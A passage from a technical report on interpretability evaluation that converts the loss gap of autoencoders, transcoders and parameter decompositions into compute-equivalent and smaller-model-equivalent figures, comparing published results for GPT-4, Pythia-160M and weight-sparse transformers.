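A likely reason is that the formula assumes the best split between parameters and data. Developers often train a small model on much more text than that split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model's loss changes little over most of the run, so a modest loss gap can match an early checkpoint. If limited data accounted for 0.05 of the 0.31 nats of reducible loss in the earlier example, a model with a gap of 0.13 nats would have the loss reached 1 percent of the way through the run (own calculation).

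Experiments by Bergsma and colleagues show the same pattern. When they increased training tokens per parameter, the loss fell earlier in the run and then stayed flat for longer. The difference in Bushnaq and colleagues' case could also come from the formula's constants, which DeepMind fitted to other text. Raising the loss floor from 1.69 to about 2.1 nats would bring the formula's result down to 27 percent (own calculation).

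Bushnaq and colleagues warn that comparing the measure across models assumes that the models were trained about equally close to compute-optimal. *Scaling with Collapse* suggests when such comparisons are safer. In that paper, Bergsma and colleagues divided each model's training curve by its final loss. The curves nearly coincided across model sizes when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter and averaging period relative to the length of the run. Within such a family, a replacement that raises the loss by 5 percent would correspond to about the same fraction of training in a small model as in a large one. The curves for Meta's Llama-2 family, in which the number of tokens per parameter varies, did not coincide.

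### Cost

Conmy's main objection to the measure was that it is "really expensive to compute". Loss recovered requires only the original model and the autoencoder, whereas a compute equivalent also requires facts about smaller language models. Conmy concluded that the measure was a useful alternative to loss recovered, but not a replacement for it.

Gao answered that the smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one and that many model series already include them. Three extra runs with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the original compute would add 11 percent to the training compute (own calculation). Developers usually train smaller models before a large run. OpenAI had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on these.

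The reply is weaker for outside researchers. If a developer releases only a model's final parameters, outside researchers have no training curve and may not know the training recipe well enough to train comparable smaller models. They can use published constants, with the uncertainty described above. Publishing the validation loss over the course of training would take the developer almost no effort and would let anyone use the training-curve procedure on the same text.

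### Precision

Nanda agreed in the same thread that the measure would be nice to have, but called it "a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough". The 2024 estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03. For an original loss of 2.00 and a gap of 0.13 nats, moving E up or down by that amount changes the compute equivalent from 5 percent to about 3 or 7 percent (own calculation, with the exponent held fixed). That is precise enough to distinguish 5 percent of the compute from 50 percent, but not to report two significant digits.

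The conversion doesn't help compare methods at one site in one model, because the methods rank in the same order by compute equivalent as by loss recovered.

Gao and colleagues did not specify a scaling law or a set of training runs when they introduced the measure, so readers cannot tell how much of this uncertainty applies to their figure. Papers that report a compute equivalent should also give the loss gap, the original model's loss and the curve they used, so that readers can redo the conversion if better constants become available.

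### Comparisons between sites in a network

Conmy initially also objected that compute equivalents from different sites are hard to compare, because inserting an autoencoder barely affects the loss at an attention layer, affects it more at an MLP layer, and affects it most in the residual stream. Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could always rescale the number into a "compute efficiency recovered".

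Rescaling the Gemma-7B results from the previous section gives the following figures (own calculations). They are only illustrative because they use the 2022 constants, which DeepMind did not fit to Gemma or its text. Removing the attention output at layer 13 leaves a compute equivalent of 90 percent, and the autoencoder there raises this to 94 percent. The residual-stream autoencoder at the same layer has a compute equivalent of 6 percent.

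If the score is rescaled so that removing the site counts as zero, the attention autoencoder scores close to the 46 percent of loss it recovers, because the conversion is almost linear for such small gaps. The residual-stream autoencoder still scores 6 percent, although it recovers 98.3 percent of the loss, because zero-ablating that site leaves a model equivalent to one trained with almost no compute. The rescaled score therefore ranks the two autoencoders in the opposite order from loss recovered. Rescaling also makes the score depend on the choice of ablation method, which the unscaled measure avoids.

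### Dependence on data and recipe

A compute equivalent depends on the training recipe. Better data, architectures and optimisers reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, so the same replacement model would correspond to less compute under a newer recipe. Bergsma and colleagues report that their Celerity models match the accuracy of an older model family, BTLM, with 75 percent less training compute. If the same saving applied to reaching a given loss, switching from BTLM's recipe to Celerity's could divide a compute equivalent by four with no change to the explanation.

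A replacement with no loss gap can still score below 100 percent if researchers compare compute between different training recipes. In an analysis based on earlier scaling laws, Bergsma and colleagues estimate that training with 234 tokens per parameter instead of 20 gives the same loss with 62 percent fewer parameters but 67 percent more compute. A developer might choose this to get a smaller model. If researchers then divided the compute of the most efficient run by the compute the developer used, a replacement with no loss gap would score 60 percent (own calculation). The conversion formula avoids this by taking both amounts of compute from the same curve, and the training-curve procedure avoids it by using the original run. But for a smaller model trained on more tokens, the formula gives a fraction of the compute an efficient run would have needed, not of the compute the developer used.

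Researchers should also measure the replacement, the original and the smaller models or checkpoints on the same text with the same context length. Models predict worse when they have less preceding text, and Gao and colleagues ran all their experiments on contexts of 64 tokens, much shorter than those in ordinary language-model training. A scaling law for losses on long contexts would therefore give the wrong conversion for their results.

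### Abilities learned through reinforcement learning

Both procedures count only pretraining compute, which is used to train the model to predict text. Developers often then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage isn't designed to lower the loss on ordinary text and can raise it, so no curve links reinforcement-learning compute to a lower next-token loss.

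As a result, an explanation could miss everything the model learned in this stage and still have a loss gap close to zero on web text. If the missing parts had made the model slightly worse at predicting such text, the explanation's compute equivalent would exceed 100 percent.

Researchers could in principle adapt the training-curve procedure by replacing loss with the success rate on a set of tasks. They would look for the point in the reinforcement-learning run at which the original model succeeded as often as the replacement does. The result would apply only to those tasks and would stop being informative once the model solved nearly all of them. It would also be a fraction of reinforcement-learning compute, and there is no obvious way to combine that with a fraction of pretraining compute.

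## Converting a loss gap into a smaller model

The smaller-model equivalent of a replacement model is the size of an ordinary model with the same loss. This size is easier to picture than a fraction of training compute, but a small model can match a larger one's loss if it trains on enough additional text. The conversion therefore requires a rule for how much training data the smaller model gets.

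One rule reduces the data in step with the parameters, so that the smaller model has the best mix of the two for its compute budget. Under the other, the smaller model trains on as many tokens as the original did. A forum commenter suggested this second rule as an alternative to the compute equivalent.

### Parameter counts under the two rules

Both versions follow from the two-variable scaling law. Let R_N be the original model's parameter term, A/N₀^α, and R_D its data term, B/D₀^β. Together they make up the reducible loss R. If the data stay fixed, the parameter term has to absorb the whole loss gap d:

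R_N + d = A/N₁^α

Dividing by R_N = A/N₀^α gives the smaller model's share of the original parameters:

N₁/N₀ = (1 + d/R_N)^(−1/α)

If the data shrink in step, both terms grow by the same factor, 1 + d/R, and the share is

N₁/N₀ = (1 + d/R)^(−1/α)

R_N is smaller than R, so the fixed-data rule always gives a smaller model. Its extra training text makes up for some of the missing parameters.

The fixed-data formula requires R_N. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split between model size and training data by finding the model size that minimizes loss at fixed compute. At that size, α·R_N equals β·R_D, so R_N is β/(α + β) of the reducible loss, or 45 percent with the 2022 constants (own calculation).

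We can also calculate the in-step share directly from the compute equivalent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the best model size as proportional to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. A common simplification is that the best model size grows as the square root of compute.

For an original loss of 2.00, a gap of 0.13 nats corresponds to 10 percent of training compute. The in-step equivalent then has 32 percent of the parameters and 32 percent of the data, because the square root of 0.10 is 0.32. With the power of 0.46, it would have 35 percent of the parameters. If the data stay fixed, R_N is 0.14 nats and the equivalent has 14 percent of the parameters (own calculations). The same unexplained loss can therefore be reported as 10 percent of the compute, or as 14 or 32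 percent of the parameters.

The table extends this to other gaps, again assuming an original loss of 2.00, the 2022 constants and the best split (own calculations). The in-step column uses the square root.

| Compute equivalent | Loss gap (nats) | Parameters, data in step | Parameters, data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.005 | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.035 | 71% | 52% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 32% | 14% |
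| 1% | 0.32 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1% | 0.2% |

For small gaps, the fixed-data share is almost the same as the compute equivalent. Near the best split between parameters and data, a small cut in compute raises loss by the same amount whichever one the developer cuts. For larger gaps, the fixed-data model has too few parameters for its data, so it wastes some compute. In the 10 percent row, the fixed-data model uses 14 percent of the original's compute to reach a loss that an efficient run would reach with 10 percent.

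The conversion from compute to parameters is fairly stable across different constants. With the constants from Barkeshli and colleagues, a gap equivalent to 10 percent of the compute still corresponds to 31 percent of the parameters if data shrinks in step with them, and 14 percent if data is fixed. The conversion from nats is much less stable. With the same constants, a gap of 0.13 nats at a loss of 2.00 corresponds to 21 percent of the parameters if data shrinks in step and 8 percent if it is fixed (own calculations).

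The in-step figure also depends on how developers think compute is best split between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended making a model 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. Under that rule, the 10 percent case would give 18 percent of the parameters instead of 32 percent (own calculation).

The fixed-data rule has a different weakness, which is that it can apply the law to models with more training tokens per parameter than almost any used to fit it. If the original model had 20 tokens per parameter, the model with 14 percent of the parameters has about 140, and the one with 3 percent has more than 600 (own calculations). *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) notes that almost all of DeepMind's training runs used at most about 100, and concludes that the original law does not extend to extremely long training runs. Even curves refitted to include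 such runs fit a 150-million-parameter model poorly. For large gaps, researchers would do better to train a few small models than to rely on the formula.

Many original models were also trained on more data than is optimal for their compute. In the previous section's example of such a model, a gap of 0.13 nats corresponded to a point 1 percent of the way through training. With fixed data, the same gap corresponds to a model with 30 percent of the parameters (own calculation). The original model learned little from most of its training text, so cutting its data raises the loss much less than cutting its size by the same factor.

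### Comparison with a named model

Researchers can skip the formula and name an existing model that predicts equally badly. One example is the earlier estimate that recovering 98 percent of GPT-4's loss from a unigram or bigram baseline would leave a model about as good as GPT-3.5. A participant in the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues made this estimate and added that the numbers needed checking. The comparison is more vivid than a score of 98 percent because many people have used both models and know what the weaker one can't do.

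It does not give a parameter count, however, because OpenAI did not publish the size of either model when it released them. GPT-2 is a better case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 medium, with 355 million, on the same text with the same tokenizer. If a replacement for GPT-2 medium predicts only as well as GPT-2 small, its smaller-model equivalent is 35 percent of the original size under the fixed-data rule (own calculation).

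An exchange about autoencoders on GPT-2 small shows how such comparisons go wrong. Inserting an autoencoder raised the model's loss from about 3.3 to as much as 3.6. A commenter observed that 0.3 nats is roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia models all trained on the same data, so this would be a fixed-data equivalent of about 15 percent of the parameters. The 2022 constants predict a similar difference, 0.23 nats (own calculations).

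Another commenter thought something like this was probably true, but replied that the two losses were not comparable because they were measured on different datasets, OpenWebText and the Pile, and the models had different tokenizers. The GPT-2 family also had no model smaller than GPT-2 small to use instead. Attaching autoencoders to GPT-2 medium and large would avoid these problems.

Converting losses to bits per byte puts them in the same units across tokenizers, but doesn't correct for differences in how the models were trained. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, is four times the size of Chinchilla. DeepMind trained both with the same compute budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla predicts every part of the Pile better. If one replacement for a still larger model matched Gopher's loss and another matched Chinchilla's, the second would be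 the better replacement but would get the smaller parameter count.

Chinchilla had four times as much training data, which explains much of its advantage, but DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser and stored the weights more precisely during training. These two changes alone clearly lowered the loss in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. The ranking of models can also change with the text used to test them. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, predicts mathematics problems and Ubuntu chat logs better than Chinchilla but does worse on most other parts of the Pile.

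Dmitry Vaintrob's January 2025 post *Dmitry’s Koan* recommends comparing only base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, because fine-tuning raises the loss unpredictably. Some models could also lower their loss by becoming more confident in their top predictions, without gaining any knowledge. A comparison between named chat models could reflect either effect.

Two models with the same loss can still fail on different tokens. Another participant in the dialogue argued that most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lies in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. A replacement for GPT-4 with GPT-3.5's average loss could be slightly worse everywhere and still get those answers right, or it could fail in exactly those places.

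### Effective parameter counts in pruned models

In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained language models while pruning them, which means deleting some of their weights. At regular intervals, their algorithm deletes the smallest remaining weights, a fixed fraction each time, and then continues training. They found that the scaling law for ordinary models also predicts the final loss of these pruned models if N is the average number of weights during training.

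Experiments tested this with pairs of models. One model in each pair started with 138 million prunable weights and had 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of them removed during training. The other was an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens, with a constant size equal to the pruned model's average size. The two models in each pair ended with similar losses, and the result also held for models with more than a billion parameters.

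A pruned model's effective size can be much larger than its final size. Jin and colleagues got near-best results by starting pruning after 25 percent of the training compute and ending it after 75 percent. With that schedule, a network that loses 80 percent of its weights averages about 40 percent of its original size during training (own calculation). It therefore predicts as well as an ordinary model with about twice as many weights as it has left.

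The result doesn't apply directly to replacement models, because researchers usually build these after training and don't train further to repair the damage. It does show that counting the parts left in a network can't replace finding an ordinary model with the same loss. The parameter decomposition described earlier needs a small fraction of its parts at each position, but its smaller-model equivalent depends only on its loss.

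Researchers also need to say which parameters they count. Jin and colleagues count only the weights in linear layers, which leaves out the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. By this count, their smallest model is 10 percent of the size of their largest, compared with 12 percent by total parameters (own calculation). Kaplan and colleagues also left out embeddings, but DeepMind included them.

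### Degrading the same network

Vaintrob's alternative in *Dmitry's Koan* is to find a damaged version of the original network that has the same loss as the replacement model, so no separately trained models are needed. Vaintrob calls this natural degradation. The damaged weights should be chosen at random from all the settings that are close to the trained weights and have the required loss.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling algorithm, can find such weights. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, as in ordinary training, and then adds random noise. In the idealised version, the algorithm visits weights w near the trained ones with probability proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where L(w) is the loss and T is a temperature. Raising T increases the average loss, so the researcher can raise it until the average loss matches the replacement model's.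 Vaintrob estimates that this takes an amount of compute somewhere between fine-tuning and retraining the network, depending on how unbiased the sample has to be.

The noise should destroy some circuits before others. Suppose many weights store a quotation that appears a few dozen times in the training data. Scrambling them hardly changes the average loss, and there are far more scrambled settings than intact ones, so a random sample will usually have lost the quotation. Scrambling the weights that handle common grammar would raise the loss too much, so a random sample will usually keep them intact. In a comment on *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob describes the temperature as a threshold for how much a circuit must lower the loss, relative to its description length, to survive the noise.

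Networks learn circuits in a different order. According to Vaintrob's follow-up post, *The memorization-generalization spectrum and learning*, training tends to find small circuits first, even if larger ones would reduce the loss more for their size. An early checkpoint and a degraded network could therefore have the same loss but contain different circuits. Vaintrob considers checkpoints poorly suited to separating general abilities from memorisation, because networks often learn less general behaviours first.

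### The local learning coefficient

Langevin sampling also provides an estimate of the degraded network's complexity, called the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, this volume follows a power law:

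V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in all n directions, the settings within ε fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(n/2), so λ is n/2, half the parameter count. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ, and one whose effect grows as the fourth power adds a quarter instead of a half (own derivation). 2λ is therefore an effective parameter count, which is why Vaintrob writes that λ "has the units of parameter count".

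λ can also be read as a description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use codes that give a network a shorter description when the volume of equivalent weight settings is larger, because the weights need less precision. Describing the network to within a tolerance of ε takes about λ·log(1/ε) nats. They compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher λ were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship between λ and compressibility was linear over much of training.

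This supports using λ to compare versions of one network, but not yet to state an exact equivalent size. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and Urdshals and colleagues offer their compression results partly as an independent check on the estimates. The theory also applies to very small ε, whereas replacement models often have gaps of 0.1 nats or more. Researchers usually estimate λ at a precision set by the number of training examples. Vaintrob proposed also estimating it at a coarser precision, set by the loss difference between the model and a state-of-the-art model, to see how much the estimate changes.

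Natural degradation removes most of the confounds in named-model comparisons. The tokenizer, architecture and training history are necessarily the same, and researchers don't need a rule for the smaller model's data. The method also works for a network with no smaller models in its family or published checkpoints, as long as researchers have its weights and suitable text.

However, it assumes that noise removes circuits fairly cleanly. A commenter on *Dmitry's Koan* suggested that some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, may appear suddenly at a certain scale instead of improving gradually. Vaintrob agreed that noise would only partly switch off many behaviours. In physics, heating can isolate a particle because it overcomes different forces at very different temperatures, but neural networks probably lack such clear separations. Vaintrob also conceded that loss may not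 be the best measure of precision.

### Why use an intermediate network?

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, liked the idea of expressing losses as compute or model size but questioned the need to construct a degraded network, since researchers want to explain the original. If they only need a network with a certain loss, they could move the weights in a straight line until the loss is high enough. He also doubted that the sampled network would be the most general one at that loss. One network might combine very general circuits with pure memorisation, while another with the same loss might have only circuits between those extremes.

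Vaintrob's answer was more about experiments than measurement. Interventions on a network usually damage it, which makes it hard to tell whether an apparent circuit is real or an artefact of the intervention. *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments* recommends repeating the experiment on degraded versions of the network. If, at some level of degradation, the intervention no longer raises the loss but the effect remains, the circuit is more likely to be real. Vaintrob compared this to heating hydrogen gas until the molecules break apart and the atoms can be studied alone.

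That answer justifies using degraded networks to test circuits, but an explanation's loss can be compared with other models' losses without them. Heimersheim had assumed that the purpose was more than finding an equivalent parameter count. Here, finding that count is the purpose, and the intermediate network is useful because its λ gives the count. Moving along a straight line through weight space would reach the same loss without giving an estimate of λ.

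## Reported compute equivalents

Researchers have published very few compute equivalents. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of only one besides their own, the 10 percent that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports a third, for a small model in the Pythia family.

| Source | Model | What the researchers replaced | Compute equivalent |
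|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream at one layer | 10% |
| *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* | Pythia-160M | One MLP layer | About 25% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67-million-parameter model | Every weight matrix except the embeddings | 8% to 82%, depending on which parts are on |

### A sparse autoencoder on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues attached their autoencoder to the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer near the end, where the model should represent many features, but not so late that the layer specialises in predicting the next token. The autoencoder had 16 million features, and they trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, in contexts of 64 tokens.

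The paper gives the score against zero ablation, 98.2 percent, only in a footnote. The main text reports the 10 percent of pretraining compute.

This means one tenth of the compute, not 10% less. In the earlier example of a model with a loss of 2.00, a tenfold reduction in compute corresponds to a loss gap of 0.13 nats, while a 10% reduction corresponds to a gap of 0.005 nats.

Outsiders can't repeat the conversion without the scaling-law details, but the two scores are compatible. If GPT-4's loss was 2.00 and the gap was 0.13 nats, a score of 98.2 percent implies a loss of about 9.3 nats after zero ablation (own calculation). This is plausible, since Pythia-2.8B has a loss of 11.68 after zero ablation.

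The 10 percent figure for GPT-4 is for an autoencoder at a single layer. To study circuits that run through several layers, researchers have to insert several autoencoders at once, and the errors build up. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports a loss of 3.55 nats with three autoencoders inserted and 7.83 nats with seven.

### One MLP layer of Pythia-160M

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* attempts to replace part of a network with written descriptions of what it does. The first step, replacing one MLP layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, by itself raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25 percent of the data. Since the model's size is fixed, that is also 25 percent of the compute.

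The loss of successive checkpoints on the test prompts did not fall steadily, so a more precise figure was not possible. Pythia-160M was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 1,800 per parameter (own calculation). Loss hardly changes late in such a long run, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a wide range of checkpoints.

The researchers then replaced the transcoder's feature activations with predictions. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read a description of each feature along with the text and rated from zero to ten how strongly the feature should activate. These predictions degrade the model further, so the 25 percent is an upper limit for the written explanation. The researchers worked on a single MLP layer because they expected rewriting all the MLP layers to make the model unusable.

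### A decomposition of a whole small model

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers, each with four attention weight matrices and two MLP weight matrices. They decomposed all 24 matrices but not the embeddings. The 24 matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, or 42 percent (own calculation).

Each part has an estimated importance from 0 to 1 at each position. A replacement model multiplies each part by a number called a mask, where 0 switches the part off and 1 leaves it fully on. Every replacement in the table also leaves out the small remainder that the parts don't cover. The compute figures come from the original model's training curve.

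| Masks | Loss | Compute equivalent | Loss recovered, uniform guess (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| Every part on | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Random, between the part's importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| On if importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| On if importance is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0% |
| Equal to the part's importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5% |
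| On if importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The last column uses the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, 10.83 nats, as the baseline. The best and worst replacements differ by a factor of ten in compute equivalent but by less than four percentage points on this measure, which makes all the replacements look nearly complete.

The rows test different claims. The row with every part switched on tests only whether the parts add up to roughly the original weights. A decomposition could pass this test without finding any structure, because all the parts are active on every input. Even in this test, leaving out the remainder increases the loss as much as an 18 percent cut in training compute would.

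Random masks test the importance estimates by checking whether parts rated unimportant can be weakened in any combination without changing the output. A part with zero importance still runs at half strength on average (own calculation), so the masked model uses thousands of parts at every position and is not a sparse explanation.

The direct test of a sparse explanation is to keep the parts with an importance above zero and switch off the rest. On average, 205 parts remain at each position, about 2 percent of those in use. Switching off the other 98 percent raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so those parts do have some effect. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8 percent of its training.

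Raising the threshold to 0.1 makes almost no difference, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a sign that parts with very low importance contribute little. Setting each mask equal to the part's importance is a stricter test. Under the method, each part can supposedly be weakened as far as its importance, and this test weakens all of them that far at once. The threshold of 0.5 goes beyond that claim, because it switches off parts whose importance values mark them as partly needed. The sparse explanation therefore has a compute equivalent of roughly 9 to 12 percent.

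Masks chosen to do harm give much worse results. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging masks that the importances allow. They measured the damage as KL divergence, the distance in nats between the replacement's predictions and the original's. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. If the original model's probabilities were accurate, a divergence of 0.83 would raise the loss by 0.83 nats, much more than any row of the table. A uniform guess can't diverge from the original by more than 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the replacement is much worse than guessing (own calculations). The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to such long searches, but argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

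### Is the decomposition better than the GPT-4 autoencoder?

GPT-4's autoencoder recovers 10 percent of the compute when it replaces a single layer. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues recovers between 8 and 27 percent when it replaces every layer, which is harder, and they consider this result favourable compared with GPT-4's. But the 27 percent comes from random masks, which leave thousands of parts partly on, whereas the autoencoder uses only a few of its features at a time. The sparse explanation is the appropriate comparison, and it recovers 9 to 12 percent, about the same as GPT-4's autoencoder.

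The compute equivalent of a gap also depends on how strong the model is. The sparse explanation's gap of 0.23 nats would correspond to 27 percent of the compute for a model with a loss of 2.71, but only 3 percent for one with a loss of 2.00 (own calculations with the 2022 constants). The method would have to reconstruct a stronger model more accurately to keep the same compute equivalent, and nobody has shown that it can.

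The papers may also use different conversions. For the sparse explanation, the formula gives 27 percent and the training curve gives 11.8 percent. For the last row of the table, the figures are 18 and 8.0 percent (own calculations). If Gao and colleagues used a scaling law for GPT-4, the conversion alone could account for a twofold difference between the papers.

The researchers' caveat that both models should be about equally close to compute-optimal also applies to this comparison. The table suggests that the small model trained on more text than is optimal, which would lower its compute equivalents. Its loss fell by 0.30 nats between 8 and 82 percent of training, while the 2022 constants predict a fall of about 0.45 nats for a compute-optimal model with the same final loss (own calculation). If it did train on too much text, the comparison understates how good the decomposition is. However,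 a higher loss floor for the training text would also make the fall smaller than predicted, and OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's training for outsiders to check that model in the same way.

The Pythia result is better evidence for the decomposition because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to the 67-million-parameter model, and both compute equivalents come from training curves. Replacing one MLP layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder raised its loss to that of a model trained with 25 percent of the compute. For the sparse decomposition of the whole 67-million-parameter model, the equivalent was 12 percent. However, the two models had different training runs, and Pythia's was unusually long for its size.

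Comparing methods on the same model avoids all of these problems. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with transcoders and compared the loss with that of their decomposition. For the same number of active parts, the decomposition raised the loss less under all three of their ways of counting parts. The training goals gave the decomposition an advantage, since it was trained to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders only to reproduce each layer's activations. When the training goals matched, the decomposition was no longer ahead in every comparison, although it performed better when the test differed from the training goal.

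Evidence also suggests that the method doesn't yet work on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five text examples, four that activated the same part and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It chose correctly 37 percent of the time for GPT-2 small, 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. In a similar test on the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found their parts about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

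Cao and colleagues had less reason to tune the older method because they were presenting a rival one, which scored between 57 and 68 percent. But the older method's scores on the two larger models stayed near chance even when the researchers counted only parts with an importance above 0.01 or 0.1, a filter that had greatly improved its scores on the small model. They suspect that the older method learns poorly in deep networks because much of its training signal comes from the model's final output, many layers away from the matrix. Adding a signal at the matrix itself raised its scores on the larger models only to 24 and 25 percent.

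### A rough estimate for other autoencoders

Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of the decomposition paper, had earlier guessed in a forum discussion that most other autoencoders would have compute equivalents between 1 and 10 percent, or worse. The guess was for a single autoencoder in the residual stream, and Bushnaq based it on DeepMind's scaling curves for compute-optimal models. The GPT-4 autoencoder's 10 percent was the best reported result Bushnaq knew of.

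Bushnaq found most papers' scores hard to convert, and so could not rule out that some autoencoder did much better. But a score of 50 percent would have been surprising for any model that wasn't tiny.

As a check, this report applies the formula with the 2022 constants to three losses from earlier sections. The autoencoder on Gemma-7B's residual stream scores 6 percent, within Bushnaq's range. The Pythia-2.8B autoencoder that recovered 90.2 percent of the loss scores 0.006 percent, although most others at that layer did better. An autoencoder that raises GPT-2 small's loss from 3.3 to 3.6 scores 33 percent, which is above the range but fits the exception for small models. The estimate looks reasonable for the residual streams of larger models, but these are only three cases and the constants were fitted on different text.

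It doesn't apply to other parts of a network, such as the Gemma attention layer whose autoencoder scored 94 percent in the same conversion.

Better evidence would be easy to collect, but the field's standard tests don't include it. *SAEBench* (2025) treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder, so it adds other tests, but it still uses loss recovered against zero ablation as a measure of reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, follows the same protocol and reports the same score. One of its two main test models is Pythia-160M, whose training checkpoints are public. Getting a compute equivalent as well would only have required measuring the loss of those checkpoints on the same test text.

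### The extra compute that interpretable models need

Researchers can train a model that is easier to explain, instead of explaining an ordinary one, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. This ratio is the inverse of the compute equivalent. If the interpretable model needs 100 times as much compute, an ordinary model could match its loss with 1 percent of that compute.

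*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) reports figures for language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer as training proceeds. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

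The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss when they replaced every other node's activation with its mean. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full.

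These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. That is a compute equivalent of 0.1 to 1 percent (own calculation), lower than any published value for replacement models.

Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros keep them from doing this efficiently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations per second for block multiplication on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with about 60 trillion for all other operations. Programs that skip the zeros would help, but the team had not managed to use them in training. The researchers also argue that no chip could make models with scattered zeros as efficient as ordinary ones, because routing each weight separately takes up extra space on the chip.

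The training method adds to the compute required. Many neurons stop activating and are wasted. The algorithm also has to calculate updates for all the weights before selecting which to keep, so training can't benefit fully from the sparsity. The researchers see considerable room for improvement. The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore reflects their current methods and hardware as well as the extra compute that sparse weights inherently require.

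The compute figure for weight-sparse models also measures something different from the other figures in this section. It is the extra compute used to train a model that is easier to explain. A weight-sparse model is not a replacement for another model, so it has no loss gap and, in that sense, no unexplained remainder. But nobody has explained the whole model. Researchers worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and could only partly untangle the one that tracks a variable's type.

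Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that sparse and ordinary models mostly have high loss on the same tokens. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two ordinary models trained from different random starting points. This makes comparing the models at equal loss more meaningful, since two models with the same average loss can be good at different things.

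The team doesn't expect weight-sparse models to match the best ordinary ones. They suggest building a series of them up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to learn which kinds of circuits to look for in larger models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a weight-sparse version would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP if it still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model (own calculation).

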